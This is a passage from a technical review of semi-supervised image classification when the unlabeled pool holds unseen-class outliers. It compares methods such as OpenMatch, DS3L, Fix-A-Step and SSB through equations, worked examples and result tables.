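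To test an unlabeled image, OpenMatch first finds the class ŷ with the highest softmax probability. It treats the image as an outlier if r_ŷ, the probability that the image belongs to ŷ according to that class's one-vs-all classifier, is below 0.5. At 0.5, "belongs" and "doesn't belong" are equally likely, so each classifier learns its boundary from labeled data, without using the share of outliers in the pool. OpenMatch ignores the other one-vs-all classifiers, even if one of them would accept the image.

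Two further losses train the detector on all unlabeled images, including outliers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{em} = -\frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big[r_j(u_b)\log r_j(u_b) + \big(1-r_j(u_b)\big)\log\big(1-r_j(u_b)\big)\Big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{oc} = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B}\sum_{j=1}^{K} 2\,\Big[r_j\big(T_1(u_b)\big)-r_j\big(T_2(u_b)\big)\Big]^2$$

Entropy minimization, L_em, pushes every one-vs-all probability towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer. This widens the gap between inliers and outliers if most images are already on the right side of 0.5, and otherwise makes the errors worse. The soft consistency loss, L_oc, penalizes differences between the detector's outputs for two random crops T₁ and T₂ of the same image. It is soft because it doesn't turn either output into a label.

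If the cat classifier gives a fox 0.55 in one crop and 0.35 in another, entropy minimization alone would push these scores towards 1 and 0. The consistency loss pulls both towards their average, 0.45, and entropy minimization then pushes them down. But if the scores were 0.65 and 0.45, their average would be above 0.5, and the fox would drift towards being accepted as a cat. The consistency loss removes the influence of accidents such as framing, but it doesn't determine which side of 0.5 is correct. Saito and colleagues say they hope entropy minimization behaves better after smoothing, and they rely on experiments to support this.

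For ten epochs, OpenMatch trains only on the labeled images and these two losses. After that, it tests the whole unlabeled pool at the end of every epoch, and the FixMatch loss uses only the images that pass. FixMatch's own confidence threshold still applies, so an image must pass both tests before its pseudo-label counts. Because OpenMatch repeats the selection every epoch, an inlier that fails early can return later. The full loss is

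$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{cls} + \mathcal{L}_{ova} + \lambda_{em}\mathcal{L}_{em} + \lambda_{oc}\mathcal{L}_{oc} + \lambda_{fm}\mathcal{L}_{fm}$$

where L_cls is the ordinary loss on labeled images, λ_em is 0.1, and λ_fm is 0 during the warm-up and 1 afterwards. λ_oc is 0.5 or 1 depending on the dataset.

### The fox in both tests

The fox from the earlier example has a softmax probability of 0.976 for "cat", so it passes the FixMatch threshold. OpenMatch also requires the cat classifier to accept it. Suppose the classifier gives the fox a score of 0.4 for "cat" and 1.2 for "not a cat". The probability r_cat is then e^0.4/(e^0.4 + e^1.2), or about 0.31, so OpenMatch rejects the fox and leaves its "cat" label out of the FixMatch loss.

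The two tests can give different results because they use different evidence. The cat classifier has trained on labeled dogs as hard negatives, so a long muzzle counts against "cat" even if the fur and ears count for it. At test time, the same rule lets the model label a fox as an outlier.

But the cat classifier wasn't trained on labeled foxes either. It learned to separate cats from the other seen classes, and the features that separate cats from horses may not separate cats from foxes. If r_cat were 0.7 at the end of the warm-up, the fox would pass both tests. Entropy minimization would then push r_cat higher, and FixMatch would train the model to label distorted copies of the fox "cat", repeating the earlier loop. Saito and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that other detection methods can share it. They suggest adding self-supervised learning, which trains features without labels,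 as a possible remedy.

### OpenMatch's results in 2021

Saito and colleagues compared OpenMatch with FixMatch, MTC and a model trained only on the labeled data. Each cell in the table gives the error on the seen classes (lower is better), then the AUROC for detecting outliers (higher is better), both in percent.

| Seen / unseen classes | Labels per class | Labeled only | FixMatch | MTC | OpenMatch |
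|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 50 | 35.7; 63.9 | 43.2; 56.1 | 20.3; 96.6 | 10.4; 99.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 100 | 30.5; 64.7 | 29.8; 60.4 | 13.7; 98.2 | 7.1; 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 400 | 20.0; 76.8 | 16.3; 71.8 | 9.0; 98.9 | 5.9; 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 55 / 45 | 50 | 37.0; 76.6 | 35.4; 72.0 | 33.5; 81.2 | 27.7; 87.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 55 / 45 | 100 | 27.3; 79.9 | 27.3; 75.8 | 27.9; 80.7 | 24.1; 86.5 |
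| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 50 | 43.6; 70.3 | 41.2; 64.3 | 40.1; 79.4 | 33.4; 86.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 100 | 34.7; 73.9 | 34.1; 66.1 | 33.6; 73.2 | 29.5; 86.8 |
| ImageNet-30, 20 / 10 | 10% of images | 20.9; 80.3 | 12.9; 88.6 | 13.6; 93.8 | 10.4; 96.4 |

OpenMatch had the lowest error and the highest AUROC in every row. On CIFAR-100, MTC hardly improved on the labeled-only model, which Saito and colleagues blame on Otsu's cut-off. On ImageNet-30, plain FixMatch did well without any outlier test. They think these outliers are easier to tell apart, so the confidence threshold alone rejected most of them.

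The table gives only a rough measure of how much the outlier test helps. With 100 labels per class on the animal task, MTC and OpenMatch detect outliers about equally well (98.2% and 99.7%), yet OpenMatch has half the error. MTC trains its classifier with MixMatch and OpenMatch uses FixMatch, so part of the difference probably comes from the learner. The FixMatch baseline is also weak. Its error is 29.8% with 100 labels per class, while Kong and colleagues got 7.6% with only 25 in their 2025 experiments. One difference in training is that Saito and colleagues used two unlabeled images for each labeled one in a batch, where the original FixMatch used seven. On the CIFAR tasks, they also tuned their settings on another 50 labeled images per class, as many as the model trained on in the 50-label runs.

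The evidence for the consistency loss is clearer because Saito and colleagues trained the same model with and without it, leaving FixMatch out of both versions to isolate the loss's effect.

| Seen / unseen classes | Labels per class | AUROC without consistency loss | AUROC with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 50 | 60.5% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 400 | 75.8% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 50 | 70.4% | 78.9% |
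| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 100 | 73.2% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet-30, 20 / 10 | 10% of images | 81.3% | 89.3% |

Applying the consistency loss to the softmax classifier instead of the detector gave 70.6% with 50 labels per class on the animal task, about halfway between the two versions. On the same task, adding FixMatch on the accepted images raised the AUROC from 81.3% to 99.3%. So FixMatch lowered the AUROC when it trained on the whole pool and raised it when it trained on the filtered pool. This is the experiments' strongest support for the idea that filtering and pseudo-labeling help each other, because a cleaner pool gives better features for the seen classes, and those features make outliers easier to detect.

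Saito and colleagues also tested whether the detector could recognize kinds of outliers that were not in the unlabeled pool. They took the model trained with 100 labels per animal class and with vehicles in the pool, and tested it on images from four other datasets. Its AUROC was 93.0% for house numbers, 92.7% for scenes, 98.7% for ImageNet and 95.8% for CIFAR-100. The average was 95.0%, compared with 80.8% for the labeled-only model and 91.6% for a model trained with labels for every animal photograph. Some of the test images may have resembled outliers in the pool, since ImageNet and CIFAR-100 also contain vehicles. On ImageNet-30, OpenMatch averaged 87.1% over six other datasets, above the labeled-only model's 78.6% but below the fully labeled model's 91.3%. Training with some kinds of outliers in the pool therefore seems to help a model detect other kinds, but it doesn't reliably replace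 labels.

On the CIFAR tasks, these results come from experiments with at least 50 labels per class. Kong and colleagues later found that OpenMatch did worse than plain FixMatch on the animal task with 5, 10 or 25 labels per class.

### Safe-Student and later filters

He, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Safe-Student for Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning With Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data*, kept the separate outlier test but based it on energy, a quantity calculated from the logits. The usual definition is

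$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

The fox's logits of 6, 2 and 1 give an energy of about −6.0. Logits of 1, −3 and −4 give the same softmax probabilities but an energy of about −1.0. Energy can therefore distinguish an image with no high logit from one with a high logit, even when their confidence is the same. Safe-Student uses a difference between energies, called energy-discrepancy, so its score may not behave exactly as in this example. A teacher model uses the score to select which unlabeled images a student model trains on as members of seen classes.

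Safe-Student also trains on the outliers it detects. According to *CaliMatch* (2025), it trains the student to spread its probability evenly over the seen classes for these examples, so a detected fox would get a target of one third each for cat, dog and horse. *Rethinking Safe Semi-supervised Learning* (2023) describes most methods of this kind as having two steps, identifying the outliers and then dealing with them, and Safe-Student shares the first step with MTC and OpenMatch. An inlier that the teacher mistakes for an outlier does more harm than it would if discarded, because the student trains against its correct label. The follow-up, *SAFER-STUDENT for Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning With Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data*, attributes the limits of detection to unsuitable scores, uncalibrated models and the small number of labels.

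Researchers were still proposing filters in 2025 and 2026. Kong and colleagues trained ten classifier heads on the same features and used their disagreement as the outlier score, because heads with different biases tend to agree on inliers but not on outliers. They kept Otsu's cut-off, τ_open, but softened its effect because they had found that rejecting too much did more harm than letting some outliers through. Images on the inlier side get full weight in the FixMatch loss, and an image on the outlier side with agreement score s gets a weight of (s/τ_open)^1.5. With a cut-off of 0.6, an image with a score of 0.3 would keep about 35% of its weight. Replacing full weight for every image with this soft rejection raised seen-class accuracy from 64.2% to 65.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 82.3% to 84.4% on ImageNet-30. These gains are modest next to those of the whole method over FixMatch, which reached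 59.8% and 72.7%.

*LoFT* (2025) includes a version for pools with outliers that first applies a confidence threshold and then uses a fine-tuned pretrained model to test for outliers. In *USE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved the filter to before training. They train a model on the labeled data alone and calculate the entropy of its probabilities for each unlabeled input, which is low when one class dominates. They then discard every input whose entropy is above the point where the density of these entropies first falls below that of a flat distribution. Like Otsu's method, this sets the cut-off from the data.

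Chen and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-100 and averaged accuracy over pools with 0% to 80% outliers. With 1,000 labels, it raised FixMatch's accuracy from 82.7% to 84.5% when the outliers were near and from 83.8% to 85.0% when they were far. With 200 labels, accuracy rose 1.3 points with near outliers but fell 0.9 points with far ones. They attribute this drop to FixMatch already ignoring low-confidence inputs. Methods without a threshold gained more. For example, MixMatch's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 66.0% with far outliers and 200 labels.

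Entropy is computed from the same softmax probabilities as confidence, so this filter isn't a separate outlier test like OpenMatch's. The fox's probabilities of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007 have an entropy of about 0.13, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. An outlier that a model trained only on labeled data confidently mistakes for a cat would very probably stay in the pool.

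## The view that unlabeled data must never do worse than the labels alone

The filters described so far have to decide which inputs are outliers, which is hard for inputs like the fox. Another approach avoids that decision and selects inputs only by whether training on them improves the classifier on the labeled task. It can keep a fox labeled "cat" if that helps, and it should drop a blurred photograph of a real cat if training on it does harm, even though the photograph is an inlier.

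Supporters of this view call it safe semi-supervised learning. *Rethinking Safe Semi-supervised Learning* defines "safe" to mean that a model trained with extra unlabeled data is no worse than one trained on the labels alone. *Don't Fear the Unlabelled* (Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei, 2022) uses a stricter definition, which requires an algorithm's theoretical guarantees to be at least as strong as those for training on the labels alone, because scarce labels make experiments unreliable. If a user with 150 labels sets 50 aside for testing, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of almost six points, which is more than many methods gain or lose.

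### Averaging past predictions

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Distribution Mismatch*, trace much of the damage to overconfident predictions on outliers. Their method, UASD (uncertainty-aware self-distillation), replaces the pseudo-label with the average of the network's predictions in all earlier epochs:

$$q_t(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}p(y\mid x;\theta_j)$$

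Here θ_j is the network at epoch j. The average q_t is a soft target, meaning a set of probabilities instead of a single class. UASD uses its largest value as the confidence and drops an unlabeled image if this is below a threshold τ_t. The threshold is the mean confidence on a held-out tenth of the labeled images, and UASD recalculates it every epoch. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=H(y,p)+w(t)\,\mathbb{1}\big(\max q_t\ge\tau_t\big)\,H(q_t,p)$$

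The first term covers labeled images and the second covers unlabeled ones, with a weight w(t) that grows during training.

Suppose that over four epochs the network gives an image of a fox these probabilities for cat, dog and horse: 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01; 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05; 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02; and 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. UASD averages them to 0.53, 0.44 and 0.03. A confidence of 0.53 is probably below the threshold, so UASD would drop the image, whereas FixMatch would have trained on it as a cat in the first of these epochs.

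Soft targets also weaken the loop for foxes that pass the threshold. In the earlier example, the hard label "cat" gave a slope of −0.40 and pushed the "cat" logit up. A soft target of 0.53 gives a slope of 0.60 − 0.53 = 0.07, which pushes the logit slightly down.

Averaging helps only if the network's mistakes change from epoch to epoch. If the network gives a fox image a score of 0.97 for "cat" every time, the average is also 0.97 and the image passes the threshold. The threshold also rejects inliers whose confidence is below the average for labeled images, which probably explains why UASD kept only about two thirds of the inliers in the tests by Yu and colleagues.

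Chen and colleagues tested the contribution of each part of UASD on the animal task with 400 labels per class. When the unlabeled pool contained only vehicles, the labeled-only error was 23.8%. Hard targets without a filter raised it to 27.4%, and adding the filter lowered that only to 25.5%. Soft targets without a filter gave 23.1%, and the full method gave 22.6%, so the soft targets accounted for most of the improvement. Because the pool contained no inliers, the gain over the baseline must come from something other than finding them, perhaps from the averaging itself.

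On CIFAR-100, with 50 seen classes, 100 labels per class and half of the unlabeled classes unseen, training on the labels alone gave an error of 39.8%, compared with 43.3% for pseudo-labeling and 35.9% for UASD. UASD has no theorem guaranteeing that it will beat the labels alone in other settings. Like UASD, *Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees* smooths pseudo-labels with averaged past predictions, but its guarantees cover shifts in the data distribution, not unseen classes.

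### Learning a weight for each input

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data*, let the labeled loss determine how much each unlabeled image counts. In their method, DS3L, a small function w with parameters α gives every unlabeled image x_j a weight. Training then has two levels:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(x_i;\hat\theta(\alpha)),\,y_i\big)$$

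$$\hat\theta(\alpha)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)+\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+m}w(x_j;\alpha)\,\Omega(x_j;\theta)$$

The inner level, in the second line, finds the network parameters θ̂ that minimize the loss on the n labeled images plus the weighted loss Ω on the m unlabeled ones. In the main experiments, Ω was the squared difference between the predictions for an image and for a noisy copy of it. The outer level, in the first line, chooses the weights α so that the trained network has a low loss on the labeled images. Unlike the weights Kong and colleagues derive from disagreement between classifier heads, these weights depend on the labeled task.

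Solving the inner problem again after every change in α would take far too long. DS3L therefore takes one training step on the network, measures how the labeled loss at the new parameters depends on α, and then takes one step on α. This still takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

The calculation is easier to follow if each input has its own weight w_j, as in the variant by Zhao and colleagues. With a step size η for the network and L for the labeled loss, the effect of a weight on the labeled loss after one step is

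$$\frac{\partial L(\theta_{t+1})}{\partial w_j}=-\eta\;\nabla L(\theta_{t+1})\cdot\nabla\Omega_j(\theta_t)$$

If the gradients of the input's loss and the labeled loss point the same way, their dot product is positive, and increasing the input's weight lowers the labeled loss. If they point in opposite directions, decreasing the weight lowers it.

For example, take a model with a single parameter θ and a labeled loss of ½(θ − 2)², so that the labels alone give θ = 2. The pool contains an inlier with loss ½(θ − 3)² and an outlier with loss ½(θ + 2)². Training starts at θ = 0 with a weight of 0.5 on each unlabeled example and a step size of 0.1. The slopes of the three losses are −2, −3 and 2, so the weighted sum is −2 − 1.5 + 1 = −2.5, and θ moves to 0.25. The labeled loss now has a slope of −1.75.

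| | Inlier | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the input's loss at θ = 0 | −3 | 2 |
| Change in the new θ per unit of extra weight | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Change in the labeled loss per unit of extra weight | −0.525 | 0.35 |
| New weight, with a step size of 0.5 for the weights | 0.763 | 0.325 |

The procedure raises the inlier's weight and lowers the outlier's without testing which is which. It would have raised an outlier's weight in the same way if the outlier's loss had been ½(θ − 3)².

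Solving both levels exactly can rule out a better model. With weights w₁ on the inlier and w₂ on the outlier, the inner solution is θ̂ = (2 + 3w₁ − 2w₂)/(1 + w₁ + w₂). The outer level requires θ̂ = 2, which happens only when w₁ = 4w₂ (including when both are zero). Suppose the best value for new photographs is 2.4. Using only the inlier, with weight 1, would give θ̂ = 2.5, which is much closer than 2. But it would raise the labeled loss from 0 to 0.125, so it does not satisfy the outer level. In this example, the exact method can only return the labeled-only model.

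In a large network, many parameter settings fit a few labeled images equally well, and the unlabeled images can influence which one training reaches. But the outer level doesn't favor a good setting over a bad one if both have the same labeled loss. Once the network fits its labeled images almost perfectly, ∇L is close to zero and the weights hardly change.

### What "never worse" means for DS3L

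The abstract by Guo and colleagues promises a result "never worse than learning from merely labeled data". The theorem behind this is

$$\hat R(\hat\theta)\le\hat R(\theta_{SL})$$

where R̂ is the average loss on the labeled training images and θ_SL is the labeled-only model. That model has the lowest possible R̂ by definition, so DS3L can at best equal it. If the weight function can give every input a weight of zero, the exact solution always does, because zero weights reproduce labeled-only training.

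This guarantee holds even with unseen classes, because it assumes nothing about the unlabeled data, which could be pure noise. But it covers only training loss. A network can fit all of its labeled images and still misclassify a fifth of new ones, and the inequality would still hold if it misclassified half. The guarantee also applies only to the exact solution, which DS3L approximates, as Schmutz and colleagues point out.

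A second theorem covers the risk R, which is the expected loss on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(\hat\theta(\hat\alpha))\le R(\hat\theta(\alpha^*))+\frac{3\lambda+\sqrt{4d\ln n+8\ln(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}$$

Here α̂ is the learned weighting, α* is the best one, d is the number of parameters in the weight function, and λ bounds how fast the loss changes with α. The paper prints the two risks in the opposite order, but that version would hold trivially because α* is the best weighting, so the order here is presumably the intended one.

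The bound compares the learned weighting with the best weighting, not with labeled-only training. If the weights can all be zero, the best weighting is at least as good as labeled-only training, so the learned one is worse than labeled-only training by at most the last term. With 2,400 labels, d = 100 and δ = 0.05, this term exceeds 1.1 even without the contribution from λ, so the bound rules out nothing for a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate. Both levels also use the same labeled images, so the outer loss isn't an independent estimate of the loss on new images. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by using a separate labeled validation set for the outer level, but this uses up scarce labels. Their theorem guarantees only that the procedure converges.

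The experiments are more encouraging than the theorems. On MNIST, with ten labels for each of six digits, many other methods fell below the labeled-only baseline when 40% of the unlabeled images came from unseen classes. DS3L stayed above the baseline even when more than 60% did. Its weights also separated inliers from outliers better than confidence did, with an AUROC of 89.5% versus 85.0% on CIFAR-10 with 60% outliers. Zhao and colleagues argue that the one-step approximation can still hurt DS3L considerably, and propose using several inner steps or a more exact gradient, both of which require more computation.

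### Dropping updates that conflict with the labels

Huang, Sidhom and colleagues (2022), in *Fix-A-Step*, use the same dot product more simply. For each batch, their method calculates the gradient g_L of the labeled loss and the gradient g_U of the unlabeled loss, and then updates the network by

$$\theta\leftarrow\begin{cases}\theta-\epsilon\,(g_L+\lambda g_U)&\text{if } g_L\cdot g_U>0\\ \theta-\epsilon\,g_L&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

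The rule ignores the unlabeled images in a batch if their combined gradient opposes the gradient from the labeled images. It needs no outlier detector and adds almost no training time.

The rule guarantees that every update lowers the labeled loss on the current batch if the step is small enough. This is because the dot product of the update direction −(g_L + λg_U) with g_L is −|g_L|² − λ g_L·g_U, which is negative whenever g_L·g_U is positive. Like the first DS3L theorem, the guarantee holds with unseen classes because it assumes nothing about the unlabeled data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover the full labeled set, because a step that helps one batch may hurt another, and that too large a step can raise the loss. They also note that the rule doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy.

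The rule accepts or rejects the batch as a whole, so it can let outliers through. Suppose g_L is (1, 0), and the inliers in the batch contribute (0.6, 0.2) to g_U while the outliers contribute (−0.4, 0.3). Then g_U is (0.2, 0.5) and its dot product with g_L is 0.2, so the update includes the outliers even though they oppose the labeled gradient. In a batch with more outliers, the rule might discard the useful inliers along with them.

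Fix-A-Step also blends labeled images with other images, including unlabeled ones from any class, before it calculates the labeled loss. This makes the labeled task harder and probably helps prevent the labeled gradient from vanishing. Huang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on the animal task with 400 labels per class and no animals in the unlabeled pool.

| Seen-class accuracy | Π-model | VAT | FixMatch |
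|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified method | 73.90% | 73.87% | 78.45% |
| With the gradient rule | 74.50% | 75.35% | 79.73% |
| With blending | 77.25% | 77.87% | 81.53% |
| With both | 79.18% | 78.52% | 82.73% |

Most of the improvement comes from blending, which adds 3 to 4 points but has no safety guarantee. The gradient rule, which provides the guarantee, adds 0.6 to 1.5 points.

Fix-A-Step also did well in a more realistic test, in which Huang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize four standard views in heart ultrasound images. They used 56 labeled patient studies and 353,500 unsorted, unlabeled images, which probably included other views. Fix-A-Step improved all three methods they tried and took them above the labeled-only baseline. The gains carried over to images from hospitals in Britain and France.

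### Removing the bias from the loss

Schmutz and colleagues start from a statistical problem. The average loss on randomly chosen labeled images is an unbiased estimate of the risk, but adding a loss on unlabeled images makes the estimate biased. Their correction subtracts the same kind of loss on the labeled images:

$$\hat R_{DeSSL}(\theta)=\bar L_{lab}(\theta)+\lambda\,\big[\bar H_{unl}(\theta)-\bar H_{lab}(\theta)\big]$$

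The bars mark averages over the labeled (lab) or unlabeled (unl) images. L is the ordinary loss, and H is a loss that can be computed without a label, such as the entropy of the prediction or the loss on a pseudo-label. If the two sets of images are alike, the two averages of H have the same expected value, so they cancel in expectation.

Cancellation can still help because it may reduce the variance of the risk estimate. With the best λ, that variance is 1 − (n_u/n)ρ² times the variance of the labeled-only estimate, where n_u of the n images are unlabeled and ρ is the correlation between L and H. If 90% of the images are unlabeled and ρ is 0.5, the variance falls by 22.5%. But finding the best λ requires the covariance of L and H, and Schmutz and colleagues got unsatisfactory results when they estimated that covariance from a few labels.

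The guarantees are stronger than those of DS3L and Fix-A-Step. The estimate is unbiased for every λ, the trained model approaches the best one as the data grows, and a bound limits the loss on new data. The last two results need standard technical conditions, such as a well-separated best model or a bounded loss. All three assume that labels are missing completely at random, meaning that an image's chance of having a label doesn't depend on its content or class.

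Unseen classes violate this assumption, since a fox has no chance of being labeled if "fox" isn't a seen class. The resulting bias is easy to calculate. Let o be the outlier share of the pool, and let H_in and H_out be the average values of H on inliers and outliers. Even if labels are missing at random among the inliers, the two extra terms have an expected value of

$$\lambda\big[(1-o)H_{in}+o\,H_{out}-H_{in}\big]=\lambda\,o\,(H_{out}-H_{in})$$

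This term is zero only if H has the same average on inliers and outliers. With λ = 1, o = 0.4, H_in = 0.2 and H_out = 0.9, it is 0.28. If H is entropy, training can lower the term by making the network more confident on outliers and less confident on inliers, the opposite of what a classifier needs with a mixed pool. Schmutz and colleagues leave mismatched distributions to future work, so their claims don't cover this failure.

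The correction can help when all classes have labels. On a small set of skin images with one dominant class, balanced accuracy was 26.9% with the labels alone, 22.0% with pseudo-labeling and 28.8% with the corrected version. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, a corrected FixMatch reached 95.44%, compared with 95.48% for the original.

### Is the baseline strong enough?

Saito and colleagues left UASD and DS3L out of the comparison when they tested OpenMatch. The error rates reported for both were above 20% on the animal task with 400 labels per class, while their own labeled-only model had an error rate of 20.0%. A guarantee that a method will do no worse than a given labeled-only model is of little use if better training on the same labels gives a lower error rate.

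A supporter can reply that safety is relative to a baseline trained in the same way. In the UASD experiments, the labeled-only error was 24.0%, and UASD cut it to 21.9% with half of the unlabeled classes unseen. UASD's pool was also less useful than the one Saito and colleagues used, since it contained only two of the six animals instead of all six. Stronger training might lower the errors of both UASD and its baseline. DS3L can also use other base methods, and it did better than the baseline with each of the four that Guo and colleagues tried.

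This reply doesn't show that the advantage would persist under stronger training, and Oliver and colleagues found that such advantages tend to shrink. Huang and colleagues reran several methods with 400 labels per class and half of the unlabeled classes unseen. Accuracy was 74.7% for DS3L, 77.0% for MTC, 82.3% for OpenMatch and 85.4% for Fix-A-Step with FixMatch. They took UASD's 78.2% from its own paper. They also report 79.6% for OpenMatch in this setting, so gaps of two or three points mean little. DS3L's gap is larger, and its accuracy is below the 80% that Saito and colleagues got from labels alone. The objection seems right about DS3L in this form, but it doesn't count against Fix-A-Step.

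### What safety is worth without a gain

Training on the labels alone is safe and takes less compute than any of these methods. A guarantee of doing no worse than that baseline is therefore useful only if it lets someone try potentially helpful unlabeled data without risking lower accuracy. Its value depends on how often ordinary methods fall below the baseline. The 2026 experiments with the entropy filter *USE* give some evidence, because Chen and colleagues also ran each method without the filter. The table gives the accuracies without the filter, averaged over the same CIFAR-100 pools as before.

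| Method | 200 labels, near outliers | 200 labels, far outliers | 1,000 labels, near outliers | 1,000 labels, far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 64.7% | 64.7% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| FixMatch | 65.7% | 67.8% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| VAT | 61.8% | 70.3% | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| MixMatch | 62.6% | 54.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |

In all four settings, MixMatch scored below the baseline and FixMatch scored above it. A guarantee would have been most valuable for MixMatch with 200 labels and far outliers, where it lost ten points. Only matching the baseline would have given up FixMatch's gains of one to four points. These results are averages over outlier shares, so FixMatch may still have fallen below the baseline at some of them.

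A more direct check is worst-case accuracy, which Guo and colleagues recommend among other measures in a later review. It is the lowest accuracy across pools with different amounts of mismatch, and a method is safe on a given task if this stays at or above the labeled-only accuracy. Measuring it takes many labeled test images, so it can help researchers choose a method, but a user with 150 labels can't use it to confirm that a particular pool is safe. According to the same review, it is an open theoretical question when mismatched data helps and when it harms.

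Even a valid guarantee that using unlabeled data does no worse than using the labels alone would cover only accuracy on seen classes. *Rethinking Safe Semi-supervised Learning* treats assigning unseen-class examples to a seen class as a separate safety risk for classifiers that will encounter such examples in use.

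## The view that outliers should be used for training

Other researchers argue that using filters or safe weighting to limit the influence of outliers often does more harm than good. A detector trained on a few labels rejects many inliers along with the outliers, and the outliers it rejects may share useful features with the seen classes, as a fox does with a cat. These researchers deliberately train on outliers, and their methods differ mainly in the label they give an outlier.

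### Training on every confident pseudo-label

The simplest choice is to keep the classifier's predicted label. *SSB* ("simple but strong baseline"; Fan, Kukleva and colleagues, 2023) leaves the FixMatch rule for the classifier unchanged, with its threshold of 0.95, so the classifier is trained to label the fox, which scored 0.976 for "cat", as a cat. SSB also has an outlier detector made of one-vs-all classifiers, like OpenMatch's, but uses it only to flag outliers once the model is in use, not to select the classifier's training data.

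Fan and colleagues compared three ways of selecting images for the classifier on the animal task with 25 labels per class, including a detector filter like OpenMatch's and the same filter with its cut-off tuned to keep about as many inliers as the confidence rule does.

| | Detector filter | Tuned detector filter | Confidence of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the unlabeled pool used | 0.29% | 58.09% | 94.22% |
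| Inliers among the accepted images | 95.17% | 86.53% | 58.30% |
| Share of all inliers accepted | 0.47% | 93.86% | 92.14% |
| Seen-class accuracy | 47.20% | 86.53% | 91.65% |
| AUROC | 57.72% | 87.87% | 94.76% |

The untuned filter accepted about 145 of roughly 50,000 unlabeled images, fewer than the 150 labeled ones. Almost all the accepted images were inliers, but the classifier had very little to learn from.

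The table's figures also imply that about 97% of the outliers passed the confidence threshold, compared with 92% of the inliers. Of every 1,000 unlabeled images, 942 passed, of which 58.3%, or 549, were inliers and 393 were outliers. The 549 were 92.14% of all inliers, so the 1,000 images contained about 596 inliers and 404 outliers. Fan and colleagues give the utilization of outliers as 40.16%, but this can't be the share of outliers that passed. If it were, only 162 outliers would have passed, and the other 780 images that passed would have been inliers, which is more than the 596 inliers in the data.

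In the earlier notation, b/a is slightly above one, so the threshold did not help exclude outliers. At most 58% of the accepted labels were correct, but the classifier still reached 91.65% accuracy on the animals.

The tuned filter's figures are less reliable. Its accuracy and the share of inliers among the images it accepted are both listed as 86.53%, which looks like a copying error. The column is also inconsistent, because 93.86% of the inliers would make up about 96% of the accepted images, not 86.53%. The five-point gap between this filter and the confidence rule is therefore uncertain.

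### The test with a perfect filter

A cleaner test used the true labels to remove every pseudo-labeled outlier during training. Accuracy on this task fell from 91.65% without filtering to 88.28% with this perfect filter.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The 3.4-point gap comes from one split of the data, and single runs seem to vary by a point or two. When Fan and colleagues tried confidence thresholds of 0.97, 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.5, accuracy was 90.28%, 91.65%, 92.28%, 90.52% and 92.35%, with no clear trend. Removing the outliers may also have weakened the unlabeled loss. FixMatch divides that loss by the full batch size, so the loss shrinks if the outliers' terms become zero. Replacing the removed outliers with more inliers would separate this effect from the effect of losing anything the model learned from the outliers.

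Fan and colleagues explain the gain by describing many outliers as natural augmentations of the seen classes, which add variety to the training images. On CIFAR-100, the outliers that their model most confidently labeled "sea" were pictures with the sea in the background. This explanation fits the animal task less well because its outliers are vehicles. Airplane and bird images may both show sky, and training the network to give consistent outputs on distorted truck images may teach it something general about shapes. The experiments don't test either possibility.

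SSB's main results compare it with FixMatch and OpenMatch. Each cell gives seen-class accuracy, followed by AUROC averaged over outliers of the kinds in the unlabeled pool and outliers from other datasets.

| Seen / unseen classes | Labels per class | FixMatch | OpenMatch | SSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 25 | 91.9; 62.6 | 54.9; 53.3 | 91.7; 95.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 50 | 91.3; 63.8 | 91.3; 95.9 | 92.2; 97.7 |
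| CIFAR-100, 55 / 45 | 25 | 69.9; 63.8 | 67.1; 80.2 | 70.6; 82.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 25 | 63.6; 56.4 | 52.1; 68.3 | 64.2; 81.7 |
| ImageNet-30, 20 / 10 | 5% of images | 90.3; 75.6 | 78.8; 84.2 | 91.8; 82.8 |

OpenMatch did as well as FixMatch on the animal task with 50 labels per class but collapsed with 25, which supports the complaint about filters. SSB's accuracy in these experiments is about the same as FixMatch's, as expected since both train the classifier in the same way, so SSB's contribution is outlier detection. In re-runs by Kong and colleagues in 2025, SSB's accuracy on the animal task was about two points below FixMatch's with 25 labels per class, and nine to eleven points below it with 5 or 10. Some of SSB's lead in AUROC comes from simply having a trained detector, since Fan and colleagues scored FixMatch's outliers by low confidence.

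### Keeping the detector separate from the classifier

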